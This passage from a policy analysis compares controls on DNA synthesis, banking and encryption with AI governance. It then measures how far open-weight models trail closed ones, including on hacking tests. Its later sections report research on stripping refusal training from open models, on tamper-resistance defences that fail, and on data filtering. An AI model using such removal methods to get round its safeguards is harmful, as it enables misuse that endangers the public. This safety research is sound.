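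The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, has committed its members to both checks since 2009. It has estimated that its members together hold about 80% of the market. No official body publishes the share of orders that suppliers screen, or the share they screen well, so the main evidence comes from people who placed test orders.

In the best-known test, with results released in 2024, Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The sales were legal, and turning the fragments into a virus would have required considerable laboratory skill. One exercise with one virus can't establish a general failure rate, but the 95% shipment rate is much higher than a market share of 80% would seem to suggest.

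Microsoft researchers and several partners tested the screening software in a paper published in *Science* in October 2025. They used AI to redesign known toxins, without making any, and found that the existing tools missed many of the redesigned versions. Suppliers then updated the tools, which caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The fix spread quickly because a handful of developers maintained the software for many companies. Hosts of AI models could receive an improved filter in the same way, but someone running a model at home would have no reason to install it.

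Going into 2026, rules on screening gene synthesis orders lagged behind the technology. A 2024 US framework required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen, but other buyers could still use suppliers that don't. In May 2025 an executive order called for a replacement within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 backed enforceable screening for federally funded institutions and asked suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. A bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in early 2026 would require suppliers in general to screen. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025, subject to approval by the European Parliament and member states.

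Shared information matters because a determined buyer can try one firm after another. If 30 of 38 firms screened perfectly and the other eight didn't screen, a buyer who chose firms at random would need about four attempts on average to find one that didn't screen. Without a way to pass on warnings, each careful firm would see one odd order and not learn about the others. Benchtop machines that print DNA in the customer's own laboratory weaken screening further, because the supplier may sell the machine once and never see an order.

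### Banks as monitors

Nearly everyone uses money, so governments require the businesses that move it to monitor transactions. Banks must identify their customers, look for unusual transactions, and report suspicious ones to the authorities without telling the customer. Money-transfer firms and casinos have similar duties, as do lawyers and estate agents in many countries. In the 2023 fiscal year, FinCEN, the US Treasury office that receives the reports, had about 294,000 registered institutions and other filers. They sent it 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports and 20.8 million reports of large cash transactions.

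Software can check almost every payment, but law enforcement follows up on very few of the checks. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks, surveyed 19 banks about their work in 2017. Their systems raised about 16 million alerts that year, and the banks filed about 640,000 suspicious-activity reports as a result. Law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of these reports. If that rate applied to all the reports, about one alert in 625 would have led to an inquiry.

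The banks want lighter duties, and their count leaves out cases in which investigators searched the database without contacting a bank. The US tax agency's criminal division has found an existing report on the main suspect in more than 80% of the cases it recommends for prosecution. The reports seem much more useful for supporting existing investigations than for starting new ones.

Authorities recover very little criminal money. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, and that authorities worldwide seized less than 1% of such money, probably around 0.2%. Europol put final confiscations at 1.1% of criminal profits in the European Union between 2010 and 2014. Both estimates depend on rough guesses about how much criminals earn. They also don't measure any crime that became unprofitable because its proceeds were hard to spend.

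A bank can also neglect its duties for years. Between January 2018 and April 2024, TD Bank left 92% of its transaction volume, some $18.3 trillion, outside its automated monitoring. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. The bank pleaded guilty in the United States in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Prosecutors had a wealthy defendant and years of records, which they would not have in a case against a small AI host that kept no logs.

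Countries check each other through the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), set up in 1989. Teams of foreign experts review each country's laws and practice, and the FATF publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious gaps. Listing makes foreign banks wary of a country, and IMF economists estimated in 2021 that it reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of national output.

The threat has changed laws more than behaviour. In a 2022 review, the FATF found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations. But of the 120 jurisdictions it had assessed, 97% were rated low or moderate for how effectively they got private firms to prevent money laundering.

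For *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman ran a test much like the DNA orders. Posing as consultants, they emailed thousands of firms in more than 180 countries asking for help setting up untraceable companies. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens, which had faced years of international pressure, followed the rules more often than firms in the United States. So outside pressure probably affects private firms, at least when it targets the places where they operate.

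The burden falls more heavily on small banks. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined 11 banks in 2020 and found that compliance took about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest and under 1% at each of the three largest. Banks also avoid customers they consider risky. In a 2018 GAO survey, an estimated 80% of banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk. Some of those customers were presumably criminals, but cash-heavy small businesses also lost accounts, and customers without accounts may turn to unmonitored channels. Proposals to have cloud providers check their customers borrow from these rules and could have similar side effects.

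### Encryption that leaked abroad

Encryption makes a message unreadable without the right key. Until the 1970s it was mostly a government concern. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, traces what happened after academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key.

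The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to stop public funding for this research and failed. It then warned the organisers of a cryptography conference that the meeting would violate arms-export rules, and Congress held hearings. From 1979 the agency tried talking with universities instead. The two sides agreed that some security review of research was legitimate but should have limits, and the arrangement worked for a while.

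For the next two decades the government classified encryption products as munitions. Companies could not freely export strong ones unless they kept a spare key for the authorities. Exported software was often limited to 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher found one such key by trying possible values on about 120 computers for eight days. The version sold to Americans used 128-bit keys, which were far too long to find this way.

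The limits did not last, partly because encryption was easy to copy. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a strong encryption program called PGP for free in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. The federal government investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case. Supporters later exported the code as a printed book, which the rules allowed, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

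Commerce mattered at least as much, because banks, hospitals and online shops needed secure connections and American software firms were losing foreign customers to competitors with stronger encryption. The NSA's agreement with academics broke down, partly because the private sector felt excluded from decisions. In 1996 a National Research Council committee concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. Courts began treating computer code as speech protected by the First Amendment, and the government removed most of the restrictions in 2000. The First Amendment argument may not apply to model weights, because they are numbers that no person wrote.

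Vermeer thinks the controls very likely limited the spread of strong encryption. But motivated users, who were probably the agencies' main worry, could still get it. The controls also weakened everyone's security. Many products kept a weak "export-grade" option. Researchers were still finding flaws connected to it in 2015, and in 2023 they found more in a radio standard that emergency services use. A ban on strong published models could likewise weaken security if it left defenders with worse tools than the attackers who ignored it.

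### What the RAND comparison can predict

Vermeer compares encryption with nuclear technology, the internet and genetic engineering. He asks whether each posed security or safety risks, had both civilian and military uses, was hard to develop, and involved physical assets that someone could control. Nuclear technology had all four features. Encryption posed risks and had both kinds of use, but it was easy to develop and involved no physical assets that someone could control.

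The nuclear record seems to favour physical control. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten states have ever acquired them, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up. The main controls covered fissile material, weapons tests and missiles. Efforts to keep the science secret were less reliable, and a leaked secret could never be recovered. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which treat advanced chips as the equivalent of fissile material for this reason.

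Four cases are too few to establish which feature made the difference. Encryption was also the only one of the four in which the government spent years opposing a growing domestic industry. And the genetic case shows that physical control does not by itself determine the outcome. Vermeer's genetic case covers pauses in research, not the screening of DNA orders. Scientists widely observed the pause on recombinant DNA that preceded the 1975 Asilomar conference, and a Soviet delegation joined the agreement reached there, although the Soviet Union was by then secretly developing biological weapons. In 2018 a Chinese scientist broke the later norm against editing human embryos, although the work still needed laboratories, embryos and patients. Other researchers knew what he was doing and did not stop him. He later received a three-year prison sentence.

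Vermeer attributes much of the difference to agreement. The scientists of the 1970s were a small group facing a fairly narrow safety question. Embryo editing involved more people, more money and an ethical dispute that technical precautions could not resolve.

DNA synthesis has few suppliers, a physical product and wide agreement on the danger, yet nearly every supplier failed the 1918 test. Having few suppliers makes a good rule easier to enforce, but someone still has to impose it and check compliance. Banking has hundreds of thousands of monitors and no physical bottleneck, but it produces records that investigators use constantly. Visible use seems to matter most for finding out afterwards what happened.

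### Chips, weights and services

AI chips are like uranium in that they provide a physical bottleneck and come from very few manufacturers. In everyday use they are closer to Schedule 3 chemicals, which ordinary industry buys in bulk. An inspector can detect sarin in a sample, but cannot tell by looking at a chip whether it is designing a toxin or answering customer emails. Inspection also becomes impractical when computing is spread across many small sites. An agency able to make 200 visits a year could reach 500 large data centres every two and a half years, but would need 250 years to reach 50,000 small clusters. Vermeer, like Toner, doubts that physical control would still work once ordinary computers could create dangerous models.

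Weights share nearly every feature of encryption software that weakened the export controls. They are easy to copy, foreign developers publish their own, and businesses want them. Vermeer warns policymakers against any mechanism that depends substantially on controlling the distribution of software or weights. Weights do need more hardware than an encryption program, which leaves some control over large-scale use. AI could probably also do more harm than the NSA feared from encryption, so a government might accept higher economic costs to slow the spread, though it would still have to expect the most determined users to get a copy.

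AI services most resemble banks and DNA suppliers, since hosts can check their customers and warn each other about people they have banned. The financial record suggests that such checks would help investigators more than they would prevent misuse, and that small hosts would spend proportionately more on them. The DNA tests suggest that a regulator could also, at low cost, send hosts requests they ought to refuse and publish how many hosts fulfilled them. A grey list might press countries that shelter careless hosts, provided those countries need something from abroad, such as chips or payment services.

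For AI that is cheap to develop but still dangerous, Vermeer recommends shared norms and cooperation between governments and the private sector, as in genetic engineering. This approach would suit hospitals, universities and established hosts, which answer to colleagues and funders. It seems much less likely to work for someone alone with a downloaded model, who doesn't need a laboratory or anyone's approval.

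Agreement on the danger was the feature most clearly missing when Vermeer wrote in 2024. A call the previous year for a pause in AI development had failed, and many of its signatories kept developing AI. Even such agreement may not be enough. Hatz recounts the argument that the Soviet Union rejected America's 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The later non-proliferation treaty became possible once both superpowers were vulnerable and each wanted to stop the weapons spreading further.

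Vermeer thinks an incident that made the risks of AI obvious to the public could change attitudes. Something similar happened in Japan, where parliament outlawed making or possessing sarin within about a month of the Tokyo attack.

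## How far capable AI has spread

How much these controls can still achieve for AI depends on what people already have. Researchers can measure fairly well how far downloadable models trail the best closed ones, because they can give both the same tests. They know much less about who runs the downloadable models, since private use leaves few traces.

### Four months on Epoch's index

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the most capable closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. They work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines test results into the Epoch Capabilities Index.

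The index puts models that took different tests on one scale. Its basic equation is score = σ(a(C − D)), where C is a model's capability, D is a test's difficulty, a is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Epoch estimates these values for all models and tests together from a large table of results. To express the gap between open and closed models in time, Epoch checks when closed models reached the capability level of the best open model.

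Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, according to Epoch AI. Each model's score is highly uncertain. The interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the scores of both GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026. Most intervals for recent models extend upwards by about the same amount, so the scores probably share much of this error, and the average gap is more certain than any one score. Epoch estimated that gap at 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI Quantifies the Open vs. Closed AI Gap*.

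By Epoch AI's figures, the frontier rises by 14 points a year, so a gap of 8 points should equal a lag of about seven months rather than four. The two measures differ partly because the frontier moves in jumps. GPT-5.1 scored 149.7 in mid-November 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 five days later, so an open model that scores anywhere between them is matched to nearly the same date. The lag in months is the age of the closed model that an open one has matched, while the gap in points is how far the open model still trails the frontier.

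The lag also depends on when someone measures it. The engineer Sebastian Raschka counts the days between an open model's release and the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026. By December 3 it was still the best open model, and the closed model it had matched was 93 days old. The lag is therefore shortest on release day and grows daily until the next open release.

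All these measures of lag start when a company releases a closed model, although the capability exists before then. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They estimate a delay of 114 days for a more recent Anthropic model. Adding 114 days to Epoch's four months gives a diffusion lag of nearly eight months from the capability's first appearance. This longer figure is the relevant one for a government that learns of a capability while the developer is still testing it.

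### Hacking tests

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, puts two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in dangerous cyber capabilities. Through most of 2025, the institute had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

AISI gave the models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest would suit a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest needed ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. A longer test required a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the network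 result weaker evidence because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from the result, and says it doesn't predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large jumps in April 2026. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, likewise judged GLM-5.2 four months behind on hacking but six months behind overall.

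Kimi K3 narrowed the gap but did not close it. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one run out of ten, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. With so few runs, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. A second test, which involved exploiting known flaws, showed the remaining gap more clearly. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 attempts, while the best closed models did so in 20 of 41 on average.

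The two institutes didn't say how many months behind Kimi K3 was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that a later open model, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind on a separate hacking index in October 2026. Epoch and AISI used different tasks, so this doesn't show that the gap had widened since AISI's test.

An attacker may not need a reliable model. If each run succeeds 10% of the time, ten independent runs have a 65% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts help most where failure has few consequences. On a defended network, each failed attempt might raise an alarm, but the simulated network had no defenders. A model can also be months behind the best models and still be dangerous. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

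### Public tests, private tests and real work

Developers can train a model, deliberately or not, on questions like those in a public test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the team behind the WeirdML test, therefore separates eight private tests from nine public ones. For each test, it sets score levels, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model reaching a level and the first open model reaching it.

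The resulting lag is 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones. The obvious explanation is that open developers tune their models more closely to public tests, but problems with the private tests may account for some of the difference. People who run private tests often send the questions to an outside host to keep them from the model's developer, and some hosts run open models slightly badly. At least one closed developer also had access to material from a supposedly private test. Both problems would make the gap look too large. The analysis also used an AI model to decide which comparisons were fair, though the team checked its decisions and overruled some.

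The team suspects that the lag in real work is larger still, but calls this speculation. Test results for Kimi K3.1 Pro provide some support. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reproduces a comparison that includes some of Moonshot's internal tests in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The model scored 65.7% on a test of general work at a computer's command line, less than a percentage point below Claude Opus 5.5. On the scientific version, it scored 38.1%, against 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra. It ranked first among open models but 13th overall in a ranking based on more than 17,500 real working sessions, which counts signs of trouble such as user complaints and failed commands.

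So the lag can be two months on a popular index and much longer in scientific research. Cloutier and colleagues report something similar from their own office, where they preferred Claude Fable 5 for daily work even though Kimi K3 scored higher on their chosen tests. This was partly because of the software around Claude. Someone who downloads a model's weights doesn't get the developer's software, data centres or staff.

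### Widening or narrowing

Some measurements show the gap between open and closed models closing, and others show it growing. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, describes it as narrowing. *How far behind are open models* finds that it has grown since January 2025 on both public and private tests. Doubleword's *Prediction*, a blog post from a company that sells software for running models, fits an almost flat line through 18 measures. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* relays figures from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, based on a site where users vote between two models' answers.

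| Measure | Earlier gap | Later gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities index (Epoch AI) | 3 months, October 2025 | 4 months, May 2026 |
| Hacking tests (AISI) | 6–10 months, most of 2025 | 4–7 months, July 2026 |
| Users' votes (Business Standard) | near zero, February 2025 | 3.3 points, 2026 |
| Raschka's tracker, at release (HeadTopics) | 95 days, Kimi K3 | 64 days, Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Time to match the first model of an era (Cloutier and colleagues) | 8.5 months, reasoning models | 4.8 months, agents |
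| Average of 18 measures (Doubleword) | just under 5 months | just under 5 months |

Doubleword's breakdown partly reconciles these. Open models went from 15 months behind on coding to a month or two, while the gap grew moderately on most other measures. An index weighted towards coding will therefore show the gap narrowing, while one weighted towards difficult reasoning may show it widening. Cloutier and colleagues add that the gap moves in cycles, in which a leading company discovers a new way to train models and pulls ahead, then the others work out what it did.

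Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, gives the most optimistic estimate of how fast they are catching up with closed ones. It uses data from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports Mozilla's estimate that open models lag by 4.4 months, with task length doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. That seems doubtful if open developers are catching up partly by training on closed models' answers, because this source of progress would run out near parity.

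Doubleword predicted a frontier open model for December 3, 2026. On that date, HeadTopics listed Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337 on Raschka's index and the best closed model at 368. The gap between open and closed models appears to have narrowed in coding, but there is little evidence that it narrowed generally in late 2026. A one-month change on Epoch's index is also too small to show that the gap widened generally.

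### What fits on a home computer

Most of these comparisons leave out the hardware. The memory a model needs is roughly its number of weights times the bytes used to store each one. Qwen3.6 27B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 27 billion weights. At two bytes each, it needs 54 gigabytes. Compressing each weight to four bits, or half a byte, reduces this to 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on a gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

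Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, so the same calculation gives 5.6 terabytes uncompressed and 1.4 compressed. The compressed version would fill 44 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each, not counting the memory needed for the conversation. Real files are somewhat larger than the formula predicts, because compressed formats store extra scaling numbers and often leave some parts uncompressed. Kimi K3, which has the same number of weights, takes up 1.56 terabytes. Tom's Hardware reports that one common program for serving Kimi K3 calls for at least eight of NVIDIA's GB300 data-centre chips, and that Mozilla's suggested set-up has 64 or more. Mozilla describes such models as open, but says most people who have them cannot run them.

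An owner could leave the weights on a disk and load only those needed for each token. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, or 52 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte each. A drive that reads 10 gigabytes a second would take about five seconds per token, or nearly an hour and a half for a 1,000-token answer. This might be tolerable for one important question, but not for an AI agent that has to produce millions of tokens.

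Smaller models eventually reach the level of frontier models. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models able to run on a consumer graphics card took a year or less to match frontier performance. That finding is based on test scores, which may overstate what small models can do, as public tests do for open models. In Mozilla's September 2026 chart, the best open model that fits on one GPU scores 40, about 23 points below the top score, and the best that fits on one server scores 52.6. That GPU may be a data-centre chip that costs far more than a gaming card.

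On these figures, the adaptation buffer lasts a few months against someone who can rent a cluster and about a year against someone with a gaming graphics card.

### Falling costs

Help Net Security's *Nearly half of open-source AI projects never reach production* (2026) reports that the lowest price for access to a model as good as GPT-4 fell from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in 36 months, a 50-fold drop, or about 3.7-fold a year. Cheaper chips, competition between sellers and better algorithms all contributed. These prices are for running a model, not training one.

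Estimates for training vary much more. Kembery's halving time of 8.4 months means the necessary compute falls 2.7-fold each year, while Barnett's range is 3-fold to 60-fold. If a capability needs 1,000 times more compute than a small group can afford, and the group's compute budget stays constant, it would wait 6.3 years at 3-fold a year or 20 months at 60-fold.

The measured reduction in training compute depends partly on which models are compared. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, though it marks the figure as speculative. Less than seven months later, Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher with about 5.8 × 10²⁴, an 86-fold reduction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, took 3.3 × 10²⁵, and GLM-4.6 came within a point of its score seven months later with 4.4 × 10²⁴, a 7.5-fold reduction. Grok 4 may have been an inefficient model, in which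 case the first comparison exaggerates general progress.

Researchers also use different measures of performance. Some estimate how much compute a model needs to predict text equally well, and others estimate how much it needs to pass the same exam, which a developer can achieve partly with better training data. If a stronger model produced that data, the total usually omits the compute used to build the stronger model. The high estimates may then be right about the compute a follower needs today, but not about how much it would need without a stronger model to learn from.

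### Counting holders

Hugging Face has 2.5 million public models and 13 million users, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026). Many of these models do not generate text. In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel counted more than 200,000 text-generation models there in July 2025. Among the most popular of these, the largest was about 400 times the size of the smallest.

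Download counts are a poor guide to how many people have a model. @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026) reports that by March 2026 Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million downloads and Meta's Llama models had 476 million. The Qwen figure equals 72 downloads for every registered Hugging Face user. Automated systems often inflate the count by downloading the same file again each time they start. But one person can also download a model once and pass it to a thousand others, and the count misses anyone who gets it from another site.

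Nobody has a reliable total for modified copies either. The count of more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated" covers only those whose uploaders used that word. It may include several compressed versions of one altered model, and it excludes copies kept on private disks. It also doesn't measure how much of the original safety training survives in each copy.

Internet scans measure private use more directly. In January 2026 the security firms SentinelOne and Censys reported that over 293 days they had found about 175,000 machines in 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for local models. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, so a scan finds only machines whose owners have opened them to the internet, often by mistake. If those were 10% of all installations, the total would be 1.75 million, and if they were 1%, it would be 17.5 million.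 A machine can also be counted twice if its address changes, and many of these machines run small models.

Surveys measure the use people report. Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed roughly 1,400 developers, and @IT reports that 79% of those adding AI features to software used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Only 51% of teams using open models had put them into a finished product, compared with 63% for closed models. But a developer can use an open model through a hosting company without holding the weights, and someone planning a crime is unlikely to answer a survey.

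Each hosting company can count its own traffic exactly but can't see the traffic of others. Open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, in late 2025 and more than half by mid-2026. OpenRouter was then handling 25 trillion tokens a week, while Cloutier and colleagues put a single host, Fireworks, at over 40 trillion a day, about 11 times OpenRouter's rate. Token counts also don't show how many people use a model, since one automated program can use more tokens than thousands of people. A ranking by revenue would look very different, since closed providers took 96% of the spending on models through OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

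Figures are weakest for chips outside the large data centres. Hedlin cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity, but this doesn't show how large the sites are or who controls them. There seems to be no good public estimate of the share in small clusters, and even a small share could matter. If the world had 10 million advanced AI chips and 1% of them were in small clusters, that would be 100,000 chips, enough for 12,500 servers with eight chips each. Gaming cards, which millions of people buy mostly to play games, would add to that total.

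## Tests of safeguards built into released models

Because holders can switch off separate filters, developers have to build any lasting safeguard into the model's weights. They can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, train it to resist later tampering, or leave dangerous material out of its training data. Researchers have tested all three methods by acting as hostile holders.

### Refusal training

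Developers usually teach refusal late in training, by rewarding the model for declining certain requests. This changes how the model responds but removes little of what it has learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, reports the argument that safety training is often a "wrapper" around abilities that remain. A little further training can then undo the refusals, since the model doesn't have to relearn the abilities.

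Even an unaltered model may refuse less than its developer intended. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten longer tasks to build a working attack on browser software. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than the other Chinese ones. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in their tests, and published this four days before Moonshot AI released the weights. Refusing all such work would also hinder defenders, as closed models' refusals did when Hugging Face investigated its break-in.

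CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested altered versions of 21 open-weight models with up to about 8 billion weights. They applied nine kinds of tampering, tried 40 settings for each, and kept the most harmful result. They counted an altered model only if its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than 10%.

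All 21 models failed, and each had at least one altered version that scored above 0.74 on a 0-to-1 scale of how fully, specifically and convincingly it answered harmful requests. The condition on general ability matters because a badly damaged model may comply with every request but be unable to give useful answers. A convincing answer can also be wrong, so the score is better evidence that the models stopped refusing than that their answers were dangerous.

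### Training models to resist tampering

A developer can simulate tampering during training and adjust the weights so that tampering achieves less. In a related method called circuit breaking, the developer trains the model to scramble its internal processing when a request touches on a forbidden subject. Five of the models that Hossain and colleagues tested had such defences, and all five failed.

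Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, found that defences perform much worse when other teams test them than when the researchers who built them do. Researchers often report that a defence withstands hostile fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other teams attack such defences, the best hold for several hundred steps (a step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model reads a batch of text). One likely reason is that researchers train a defence against a narrow class of attacks, and an attacker can choose a different kind.

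Defences that last longer tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) left a well-known method called TAR out of their experiments in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because earlier tests had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent.

Holders who mean no harm can also remove these protections. O'Brien and colleagues took models protected by circuit breaking and fine-tuned them on ordinary text unrelated to biology, and the protection quickly stopped working.

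### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The main experiment in *Deep Ignorance* tested whether a model is harder to misuse if it never learns the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained some on the full collection of documents and others on a filtered version.

The filter searched each document for terms common in papers on dangerous biology. Its strict version removed every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the main collection. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a second program, which kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model.

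O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with questions about fairly harmless biology that is related to biological threats. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the model did not see the choices together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss on tests of unrelated abilities, such as common sense and reading comprehension.

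They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models with safeguards added after training. An attacker has to supply the knowledge that a filtered model lacks, whereas refusal training leaves that knowledge in the model.

This result is less impressive given how little the attack would cost. It took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, or about $136 at an illustrative $4 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands more, but they think suitable text may be harder to get than computing power. They used an existing collection of 24,453 documents from a project that cost over $200,000, including its tests, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. Casper and colleagues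 are unsure whether the need for such material would be a meaningful obstacle.

O'Brien and colleagues also gave the filtered models the missing knowledge at run time. On 1,000 questions, each accompanied by a passage containing the answer, these models performed about as well as the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the passages, so it complements filtering. But no defence resisted an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

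Researchers disagree about how much this weakness matters. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper can read it without a model. But Casper and colleagues note that human experts search for specialist information better than novices do, and suspect that the same is true of models. If so, a filtered model might be worse at finding the right papers, even though it can read them. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

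### Which knowledge a filter can remove

Filtering seems to work best for a broad field of knowledge, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds it less effective against narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small share of documents, while a model can learn to be rude or to comply with harmful requests from almost anywhere. Hacking is a difficult case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

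Filtering may work better in larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford on models with up to 1.8 billion weights, in which filtering reduced the unwanted ability more as model size increased. It was still unclear whether such findings also hold for models trained on biological sequences instead of ordinary text. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were weaker than other open models of similar size and had no training in following instructions, so it is uncertain how well that paper's result applies to a model with trillions of weights.

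OpenAI had a less encouraging result with gpt-oss. It cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half before training, but the model still did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. Halving a dataset probably leaves many copies of the important facts, so this result is little reason to doubt a stricter filter. But a developer's statement that it filtered its data is weak evidence that the filtering worked unless the developer also says how much it removed.

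### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss before release

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss is the most detailed public example of a developer deliberately misusing its own model to decide whether to release the weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with skilled staff, good training software and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further.

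OpenAI researchers first trained the larger gpt-oss model until it refused almost nothing but kept its general ability. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another to be as capable as possible in hacking, using 264 practice puzzles. They compared the biology version with OpenAI's closed o3 model and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

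| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | one point higher | similar to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | lower | slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | lower | no clear difference |
| Troubleshooting experts' own protocols | lower | clearly higher |
| Average of four outside biology tests | similar | 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
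| Professional-level hacking puzzles | lower | not compared |

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The further training in hacking made little difference, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

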